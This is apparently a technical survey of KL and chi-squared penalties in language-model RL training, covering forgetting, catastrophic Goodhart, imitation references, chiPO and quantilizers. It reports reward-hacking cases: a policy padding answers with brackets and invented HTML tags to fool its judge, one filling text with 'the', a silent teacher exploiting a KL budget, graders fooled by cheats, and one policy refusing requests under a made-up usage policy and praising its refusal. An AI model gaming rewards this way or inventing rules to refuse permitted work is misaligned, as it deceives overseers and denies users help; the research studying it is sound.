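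The choice of training data can reverse this advantage. In a small classification problem, Shenfeld and colleagues built a training set whose answers were all correct and as close as possible to the original model's behavior. Training on these answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the new answers are from the old ones, and reinforcement learning is one way of keeping them close.

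DPH-RL's results fit this account in one respect. Forward KL on stored answers preserved math ability during SQL training, whereas the reverse-KL penalty in *Towards Continual Learning* failed to prevent forgetting. But because DPH-RL changed several things at once, its results don't show that penalizing forward KL prevents forgetting.

In another respect, the two seem to conflict. Llama lost about eight points in math after ordinary GRPO training on SQL, a lot for a method that supposedly forgets little. The metric may partly explain this. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and training reduces this to 0.5%. Its average accuracy falls by only 4.5 percentage points, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 27%. Pass@k therefore reveals losses of rare correct answers that would barely change an ordinary benchmark score.

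### Why the results disagree

The four comparisons calculated forward KL on different answers, measured it from different references, and judged success differently.

| Study | Answers used for forward KL | Reference | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The original model's correct answers | Original model | Greedy accuracy, pass@k, retention |
| Deng and colleagues | The trained model's answers | Replaced between rounds | Pass@1024 |
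| Yao and colleagues | The trained model's answers | Frozen model | Pass@16 |
| Dual-Mix-PPO | The recent policy's answers | Recent policy | Training reward |

The first difference may be the most important. Suppose the original model gave some answer half the time and the trained model now gives it once in a thousand attempts. About half the answers stored from the original model will be the lost answer, but a group of 16 answers from the trained model has a 98% chance of not including it. When it does appear, the k3-style estimate of forward KL for that sample jumps to about 2,600. The estimate is correct on average, but most training steps provide no information about the lost answer and a few produce a huge correction. Forward KL estimated from the trained model's answers can't work as rehearsal, which may be why forward KL helped Li and colleagues but hurt Yao and colleagues.

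The strength of the penalty also matters more than these papers allow for. In all the math and SQL experiments here, graders marked answers essentially right or wrong. With two possible rewards, an f-divergence penalty can change only the total probability of correct answers, because their relative probabilities stay fixed. If the reference sometimes answers a prompt correctly, then any forward-KL penalty on that prompt has the same target as reverse KL at some value of β. In example A, forward KL at β = 0.1 and reverse KL at β = 0.29 both make the model correct 93.2% of the time.

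The two penalties then differ on other prompts. With the same values of β, the targets are:

| Reference accuracy on the prompt | Forward KL, β = 0.1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 24.4% |

Forward KL leaves slightly more errors on easy prompts but allows far more improvement on hard ones. A comparison can therefore favor either direction, depending on how difficult the problems are and how the researchers chose β. Forward KL's advantage on hard prompts appears only if training finds correct answers. At 1% accuracy, all 16 attempts in a group are wrong 85% of the time.

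## How can a policy satisfy a KL penalty and still fail?

Most experiments in the previous section used rewards that a program could check, so high-scoring answers were usually correct. When the reward or the reference is flawed, a policy can stay within a few nats of the reference and still do things its designers would not accept. A reverse KL penalty can fail this way when the reward has extreme errors or when the reference makes unacceptable behavior too likely. A forward KL penalty can fail because it does not depend on which new behaviors the policy adds to those of the reference.

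### Rare responses with enormous rewards

In example B, one mistaken reward dominated the reverse-KL target because β was too small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that for some reward errors no β is large enough.

Whether a small KL divergence limits the average reward depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference policy. A reward is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential function of t, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than every such function. If the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any M and any positive ε, however small, some policy has an average reward above M and a reverse KL below ε. If the reward is light-tailed, a small KL allows only a small gain in average reward.

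The proof constructs such a policy, and a Pareto distribution shows how. Suppose that under the reference P(X > t) = t⁻³ for every t above 1. The average reward is 1.5, and responses above a threshold t have an average reward of 1.5t. Now raise the total probability of those responses from t⁻³ to 10/t and scale everything else down slightly. They add about (10/t) × 1.5t = 15 to the average, whatever t is. With p = 10/t and q = t⁻³, the cost is

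reverse KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference | Probability above t, new policy | Average reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The KL falls because p shrinks like 1/t while the logarithm grows only like ln t. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm would grow like t, and the same change would cost about 10 nats at every threshold. With a normal distribution it would grow like t²/2, so higher thresholds would cost more. (Under χ², the cost rises with the threshold even for the Pareto reward.)

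Aouad and colleagues give a short proof of the limit for normal rewards. For every positive s, a policy with reverse KL K can gain at most K/s + sσ²/2, where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference. Minimizing over s gives a bound of σ√(2K). For a normal reward with the Pareto reward's standard deviation of 0.87, a reverse KL of 0.0003 nats allows a gain of at most 0.02, compared with 15 for the Pareto reward.

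A policy that gives extreme responses 0.001% of the time otherwise behaves like the reference, so the harm may be small unless those few responses are dangerous. But the penalized objective is higher for policies that give extreme responses much more often. A policy that always gives responses with rewards above a million has a reverse KL of 41 nats and an average reward of 1.5 million, so even β = 1,000 wouldn't prevent it. A fixed limit on KL works better, but a limit of 10 nats, the target Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful text, would still allow such responses about a quarter of the time.

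Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed. As the KL shrinks toward zero, the average true reward must return to the reference's level because the true reward is light-tailed, but the proxy reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

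They also prove a more hopeful result. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. The factor exp(r/β) in the reverse-KL target then splits into one part for true reward and one for error, so the policy selects for true reward as if the error weren't there. (The argument needs tails thinner than exponential. With an exponential tail, the target no longer exists once β is small enough.)

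The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also analyzed a system that accepts any response above a score threshold, and found that the result again depended on whether the error was heavy-tailed or light-tailed. In a simulation of best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 samples, true reward kept rising when the error was normally distributed. When the error was moderately heavy-tailed, true reward usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined.

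### Do real reward models have such errors?

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. One, built on Pythia 1.4B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, did the same for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Suppose a policy used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama. The reverse KL would be about 0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats. Llama's average score is given as 0.333, so the policy's average would rise by only 0.01 × (2.238 − 0.333) ≈ 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which would be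 correct if Llama's average were −0.333.) Either gain is very small for that much KL. With the same KL, a policy could instead choose only from the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

These tests are inconclusive because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and because a light-tailed proxy reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that its error is light-tailed.

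A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and the theorem's limit can't be reached. But a high maximum gives little protection: if the Pareto reward were capped at a million, a policy could still raise its average reward by 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A low cap prevents the problem, and designers often clip rewards for similar reasons, but clipping can distort the goal. For example, if a stock-trading agent's penalty for losses is capped, it has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

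Independence is the weaker assumption. Gao's team saw true reward fall under heavy optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, and they give an example of how this could matter. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward and its tails are light. Yet the very highest proxy scores all come from responses with large errors, so the average true reward among them never exceeds 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a higher true reward makes a very high total more likely.)

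To see catastrophic Goodhart in training, the team had to create the heavy tail themselves. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added an error that grew extremely fast with the number of times a response used the word "the". They then trained Pythia 1B with PPO, adjusting β to keep the KL near 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote readable text that overused "the". Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment also shows how training could reach a response as unlikely as the one in the Pareto example, whose probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is too low for training to sample it directly. When slightly odd responses score slightly higher, training can reach extreme ones step by step.

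### A reference that cannot rule things out

In the Pareto example, the problem was the reward, but it can also be the reference. Designers want the policy to stay close to people they trust, but they only have a model that imitates those people.

Suppose a careful employee never deletes a customer's files, and an imitator gives deletion a probability of 1% because its training data didn't include this situation. Imitation training minimizes KL(employee‖imitator), which is only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats here, so the imitator looks excellent. A policy that always deletes the files has a reverse KL of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the imitator, but its reverse KL from the employee is infinite. A policy that is close to the imitator therefore isn't necessarily close to the employee.

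Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that more training data barely helps an idealized imitator with this problem. The imitator is Bayesian and considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. Each hypothesis starts with weight 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its program in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

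Any hypothesis that fits the data so far has a variant in which the demonstrator behaves the same way until some event E and then maximizes the reward. If E has never happened, the variant fits the data equally well. Its program is Δ bits longer, so it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. When E happens, the imitator must assign at least that much probability to reward-maximizing behavior. A policy that switches to such behavior therefore has a total reverse KL of at most Δ ln 2, or 0.69 nats per extra bit.

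The theorem says that for any reward function, any event that has never happened before, and any value v below the best achievable, some policy achieves more than v after the event at a KL no greater than a constant times

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies a given object, U is the reward function, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. The policy incurs this penalty only once, however long it acts afterward.

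The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula, but more data raises K(E) because unprecedented events become more complicated to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove, however, that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A designer with much more data could therefore relax the KL limit only slightly. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

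The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. The paper takes this premise from earlier arguments, such as the argument that an agent could secure its reward by taking control of it. The idealized imitator is also impossible to build, and real language models may assign strange behavior a lower or higher probability than it does.

### Silence on a budget of 10 nats

Cohen's team tested whether a real language model has the same weakness by training an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference model for the teacher's lines. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded.

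The researchers first tried a penalty with a fixed β, but couldn't find a good value. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy whose total KL over the conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing because the student tended to reply to silence with silence, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent used much of its KL budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies and more reward into the conversation. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons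 with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

A policy within 10 nats of a reference can do in every conversation something that the reference does in only one of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, even though it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. But they didn't measure how often real teachers do this. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can stay close to an imitator while behaving in simple, unhumanlike ways, but it doesn't test the claim that the best policies are generally simple.

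It also shows a problem with reporting KL per token. When the team made conversations longer without changing the total KL budget, the average KL per token fell. But silence was as common as in the shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more common with a budget of 20.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to keep reverse KL and change the reference. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it. In the file example, suppose one plausible model predicts that the employee always archives files, and another predicts that the employee archives them 92% of the time and deletes them 8% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the models equally would delete files 4% of the time. The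 pessimistic imitator would archive them 92% of the time, never delete them, and ask the employee what to do in the remaining 8% of cases.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The ratio of π to the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio of π to the demonstrator for every action, so

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator)

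Keeping the policy within 10 nats of this imitator therefore also keeps it within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In the example, deletion becomes impossible at any finite KL.

A parameter α determines which models are in the set of plausible models. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as likely, itself included. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it keeps more models in the set, which leads to more disagreement and more questions.

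The researchers proved that the imitator asks questions less often over time, but their bound is very loose. In a toy example with about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps. If all models start out equally likely, their bound on the sum of the cubes of the question probabilities in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

This kind of safety requires a human demonstrator who is always available. The guarantee also fails if none of the models matches the demonstrator exactly, and probably none would match a real person. No one knows how to compute such an imitator for language models, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it as a reference. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. Even a perfect imitator would not help with the Pareto reward,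 where the reference's probabilities were already correct.

### What forward KL cannot see

Reverse KL at least forbids what the reference truly never does. Forward KL doesn't. Suppose a policy gives half of its probability to an output that the reference never produces, and halves the probability of everything else. Every output that the reference does produce is now half as likely, so

forward KL = Σ π_ref ln(π_ref / ½π_ref) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

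The new output doesn't appear in this sum because its reference probability is zero. The penalty is therefore 0.69 nats whether the output is a harmless joke or working instructions for a weapon. Moving 99% of the probability to the new output raises the penalty to only 4.6 nats.

For a real language model, the difference is one of degree. This is the cost of moving half of the probability to an output that the reference produces with probability q:

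| q | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.69 | 13.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.69 | 114 |
| 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

Reverse KL penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy, but the penalty grows only logarithmically as their reference probability falls. It doesn't measure harm, so it protects against harmful outputs only to the extent that the reference policy makes them unlikely.

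The imitator's 1% chance of deleting files has the same cause. Imitation training minimizes a forward KL with the demonstrator as the reference, so putting probability on actions the demonstrator never takes raises the loss very little.

GRPO's usual k3 loss has the same weakness. It pushes down a sampled token with a weight of 1 − π_ref/π, which can never exceed 1. For a token that the policy now chooses half the time, the weight is 0.998 if the reference probability was one in a thousand and almost exactly 1 if it was one in a trillion. The corresponding reverse-KL weights are 6.2 and 26.9. A large enough reward error can therefore overcome the k3 penalty no matter how unlikely the token was under the reference.

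Forward KL is safer when nothing rewards new outputs. DPH-RL, for example, gave no reward on the prompts where it applied the penalty, so little pushed the policy toward outputs the penalty misses on those prompts.

### Does a KL penalty improve true reward at a given distance?

A penalty could be useful despite these failures if it did more than early stopping. The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. At a given KL from the reference, the penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't change the gold reward. This is expected, because the reverse-KL target is the policy with the highest proxy reward at its distance, and its definition doesn't include the true reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards, the team left it out of its other experiments.

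"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL to compare different training methods. In its experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar result. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy reward used in training or the gold reward it approximates, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behavior a great deal and add little KL.

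Later work found the same pattern in methods like DPO, which have a KL constraint built into their objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers at different distances d from the reference. The formula that Gao's team had fitted for reinforcement learning, d(a − b ln d), fit these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the results at a given KL but didn't remove the overoptimization.

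The more recent experiment, which found similar reward hacking at every penalty weight up to 0.1, used a 14-billion-parameter judge to provide the reward and a larger model as the gold standard. The same project shows that a gold standard can also be fooled. When the researchers used judges that reason before scoring, and no KL penalty, one policy learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and praise its own refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* acknowledges that its best-scoring policies were adversarial. A curve of gold reward against KL can therefore look good even when the answers are useless.

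The best evidence for the KL penalty comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares training with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization, which steers training toward policies whose reward barely changes when the network's parameters change slightly. The first three rows of the table show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the remaining rows show accuracy on math problems.

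| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math with an AI judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math with an AI judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Math with checked answers, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
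| Math with checked answers, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped whenever a model supplied the reward, and hurt or made little difference when a program checked the answers. Without a penalty, the smaller math model learned to get undeserved high scores from its judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Its true accuracy peaked early, so stopping sooner might have avoided much of the damage. But the penalty still helped in the instruction-following runs, which all used early stopping, and this suggests it can do more than early stopping. These comparisons evaluated each method at its best settings rather than at the same KL.

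Ackermann and colleagues also compared policies at the same KL. They trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts and periodically replaced the reference with the current policy. At a given KL from the original model, this gave a higher gold reward than any fixed β. In theory, the resets shouldn't matter, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so i rounds have the same target as a single round with β/i. The team concludes that the resets change the path of training, leading it to regions where the reward model is more accurate. The resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for this model, but made no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B. So for at least some models, the KL from the original model doesn't determine the true reward.

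Gradient regularization can also fail, because wrong answers, like correct ones, can lie in flat regions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, unlike the right-or-wrong grading of text. The paper describes KL as limiting the size of a policy change but not its direction.

A KL penalty can preserve cheating. Suppose the reference policy fails a programming task 65% of the time, solves it 30% of the time, and fools the grader 5% of the time. The grader rewards solutions and cheats equally, so under either forward or reverse KL, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward still cheats once for every six real solutions. As the penalty weight β falls toward zero, cheating rises from 5% to about 14% of all responses. A larger β reduces cheating only by reducing real solutions in the same proportion.

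Whether this fixed ratio helps depends on what training would do without the penalty. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training reduced the cheats' share of accepted answers below the reference's level. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, training without a penalty increased cheating until the model did nothing else, so keeping the reference's ratio would have been an improvement.

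## Does chi-squared contain reward errors that KL does not?

A χ² penalty limits how much reward errors can raise the average proxy reward, provided the errors have finite variance under the reference policy. Reverse KL gives no such limit unless large errors are exponentially rare. But the χ² limit is loose at the distances from the reference policy that are common in language-model training, and the best-known experiments seem to have mostly tested a penalty weaker than χ².

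### How far an error can shift the average

Let e(y) be the error in the reward of response y, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward, and let ē be its average under the reference. Because each policy's probabilities add up to 1,

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)(e − ē)]

≤ √χ² · √Var_ref(e)

The second line applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which the average of the product of two quantities is at most the square root of the product of their average squares. Here χ² is defined without the factor of 1/2, and Var_ref(e) is the variance of the error over the reference's responses. Both lines also hold if y is a visited state instead of a response.

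In example B, one response in a million has an error of 10, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.01. A policy that gives this response 95% of the time raises the average error by 9.5, or 950 standard deviations. Its χ² is therefore at least 950², or about 900,000.

The bound also applies to the Pareto reward from the previous section, where a policy could raise the average reward by 15 with a reverse KL near zero. That reward has a variance of 0.75, so any policy that gains 15 has a χ² of at least 225/0.75 = 300. The table shows the χ² of the policies from that example. Its last column gives the χ² for a heavier tail, P(X > t) = t⁻¹·⁵, where giving rewards above t a total probability of 5/t also raises the average by about 15.

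| Threshold t | Reverse KL, tail t⁻³ | χ², tail t⁻³ | χ², tail t⁻¹·⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 0.025 |

With the t⁻³ tail, moving the exploit to rarer and more extreme responses lowers its reverse KL divergence but raises its χ² divergence. Gaining 15 requires a χ² divergence of at least about 665, which is achieved by favoring every response with a reward above 5.5 in proportion to the excess. With a halved χ² penalty at β = 0.5, the target's average reward is only 3, twice the reference's. Reverse KL has no target for this reward, because Z is infinite at every β.

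With the t⁻¹·⁵ tail, the variance is infinite, so the bound does not limit the gain. The χ² of the exploit falls toward zero, just as reverse KL did. Capping this reward at a million would reduce the variance to about 4,000, but the bound would still allow a gain of 15 at a χ² of 0.056.

Designers can estimate the variance by checking a sample of the reference's responses against human judgment, but this can easily miss rare errors. A sample of 10,000 responses would not include example B's flawed response 99% of the time, and the estimated variance would then be zero.

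### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism is the principle of judging each policy by the lowest true reward that the data leave plausible. A χ² penalty comes close to doing this. Writing V for the variance of the error, and using the fact that 2ab ≤ a² + b²,

√(χ²·V) ≤ β·χ²/2 + V/(2β)

After training subtracts the χ² penalty, β·χ²/2, errors can inflate a policy's score relative to the reference's by at most V/(2β), no matter how far the policy has moved.

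This leads to a guarantee. Take any other policy π*, and write χ*² for its divergence from the reference. The policy that maximizes the penalized proxy reward falls short of π* in true reward by at most

√(χ*²·V) + β·χ*²/2 + V/(2β)

which equals 2√(χ*²·V) at the best β. This shortfall is called regret.

Huang and colleagues state their results in terms of coverage, the average density ratio over a policy's own responses, which equals 1 + χ². When coverage is low, the reference often gives the responses the policy favors, so the comparisons provide a lot of information about them. They prove that with n comparisons, χPO's regret against any policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage. The usual guarantee for DPO depends instead on the highest coverage of any policy the network could represent.

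No method that chooses responses using samples from the reference and an imperfect reward model could improve much on this dependence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that every such method has a worst-case regret of at least a quarter of √(coverage × mean squared reward error).

The constant in the χPO guarantee grows like e^(2R) when rewards range from 0 to R, so for R = 5 that factor is about 22,000. The proof assumes that a single hidden reward explains people's preferences. Huang's team proves that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to comparisons with corrupted labels or with noise added for privacy.

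### From DPO to χPO

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing β·ln(π/π_ref) with β·[π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref)], the version for the mixed χ² penalty. When a preferred response goes from 100 to 200 times its reference probability, its implied reward rises by 0.69β in DPO and by 100.69β in χPO. χPO can therefore fit a strong preference without an enormous density ratio.

Huang and colleagues constructed an example where this matters a great deal. Two prompts are equally common. For the first, half the time the reference gives a safe response with a reward of 0.5. It also has two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless, each with probability 1/(2n). In about 37% of large datasets, neither rare response appears for this prompt, so the reward model can't learn which is which and may pick the wrong one. For the second prompt, one common response is better than the rest by a small margin that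 shrinks as 1/log n.

If β is small, DPO gives most of its probability to the worthless rare response. If β is large enough to avoid this, DPO barely favors the better response to the other prompt. With n comparisons, its regret therefore shrinks only as 1/log n even at the best β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. With a million comparisons and the wrong guess about the rare responses, DPO's lowest possible regret is about 0.006, while χPO's regret at β = 0.001 is about 0.00006.

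Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the example requires training to change the model's parameters for a response that isn't in the data, which they say gradient-based training wouldn't do. But neural networks generalize to unseen responses, so the objection is weaker for language models than for a policy with a separate parameter for each response.

### What the χPO experiments tested

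Huang's team used a fixed set of comparisons to train Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the model's summaries against those in the dataset. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Epochs | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.005 | χPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 14.7% ± 3.9 | 50.6% ± 1.6 |
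| 2 | 50.3% ± 0.8 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 3.4% ± 1.5 | 52.8% ± 2.3 |
| 4 | 38.0% ± 0.7 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 0.5% ± 0.2 | 51.6% ± 0.8 |

The researchers call these evaluations preliminary. χPO and DPO are effectively tied after one epoch at β = 0.05, a standard DPO setup. χPO does better when training runs longer or β is smaller, so the experiment shows that it tolerates bad settings far better than DPO, but doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO. Some of that tolerance follows automatically from χPO's mixed penalty, which is stricter than DPO's KL penalty at the same β.

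Most of the runs also seem to have used a penalty weaker than χ². Large density ratios could make training unstable, so the team replaced π/π_ref in the formula with a power of it, either 1 or ¼, and gave the logarithm a weight of 1 or 0.1. They chose the power and the weight separately for different settings, while DPO had no equivalent tuning. The published hyperparameters list the exponent as 1.25 or 2, which appears to mean one plus the power. If so, only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used χ² itself, and the other five used the fourth root of the ratio.

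The fourth root is a much weaker barrier. In example B, if it were combined with a log weight of 0.1, the target would produce the flawed response 15% of the time, compared with 0.002% under χ². The team says these weaker divergences have similar guarantees, but that regret shrinks more slowly as the data grow.

### When the comparisons come from another model

Rashidinejad and Tian independently tested χPO as one of many baselines for their own method. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models in four setups. Two setups used comparisons between responses from existing datasets, and the other two used comparisons between responses written by the starting model. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on two chatbot benchmarks, one of which is AlpacaEval, where the win rates are corrected for length.

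| Prompts and responses | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, χPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5% | 13.2% | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| HelpSteer2, model's own responses | 40.9% | 42.1% | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| UltraFeedback, model's own responses | 44.2% | 44.3% | 38.4% | 34.7% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on existing responses and about as well on the model's own. This fits the theory, which assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy. If they come from elsewhere, a χ² penalty keeps the policy near the reference, but the reward model is accurate near the data. The setups also differ in another way, since the models that wrote their own responses were much stronger to begin with.

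Rashidinejad and Tian also prove that this mismatch can make χPO fail. In their example with three possible responses, a bad response is rare in the data but more common in the starting model's output. One comparison that favors it by chance is enough to make χPO fail at any β up to 1/3. This failure occurs at least about 10% of the time, however large the dataset.

Such a mismatch is common in practice. Developers often train small models on responses from larger proprietary ones, whose probabilities they can't see, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4. The paper's alternative method trains several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favors responses to which all of them assign high probability, much as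 the pessimistic imitator in the previous section used the lowest probability from any plausible model. The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, with no generalization between them.

### Applying χ² without training

A system can also apply the χ² penalty when it answers a prompt, without changing the model. Huang, Block and colleagues draw N responses from the reference and use the reward model to give each a score r. Their algorithm finds the λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages 1 over the sample. These values estimate the density ratios of the χ² target. It then goes through the responses and accepts each with probability proportional to its ratio, stopping at the first acceptance.

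This works because the target's density ratios are modest. The number of samples required grows roughly in proportion to R/β, whereas simulating the reverse-KL target the same way can take exp(R/β) samples. In example B, where R/β = 20, the first method needs on the order of 20 samples, up to logarithmic factors, while the second can take 485 million.

The usual alternative, best-of-n, has no β that can be set separately from the number of samples. Drawing more responses raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates. The χ² method can use more samples without optimizing the reward more aggressively.

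The team tested best-of-n and the χ² method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, using 8,192 samples per question. On grade-school math with the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. The χ² method led in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, but the gap was clearly larger than the reported uncertainty only on grade-school math with the smallest reward model. These comparisons used the best β for the χ² method but a fixed n for best-of-n, which might have done better with fewer samples.

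### A hard cap on the density ratio

χ² limits an average, so a policy can still make a very rare response enormously likelier. A stricter rule caps the density ratio of every response. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer follows such a rule. It ranks the reference's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in their original proportions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement from the institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

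No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. If actions have a hidden cost c(y) that is never negative and averages k under the reference, then

Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ [π_ref(y)/q]·c(y) = k/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy with the same cap has a better guaranteed result. The guarantee requires k to be small. *When to use quantilization* justifies this assumption by noting that people may forget to mention some failures in the reward but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

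Suppose the reference policy deletes a customer's files in one task out of 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 deletes them at most 1% of the time. Its χ² divergence from the reference is 99, and its reverse KL is 4.6 nats. Another policy with a χ² of 99 could delete the files 10% of the time, and one with a reverse KL of 4.6 nats could delete them 57% of the time.

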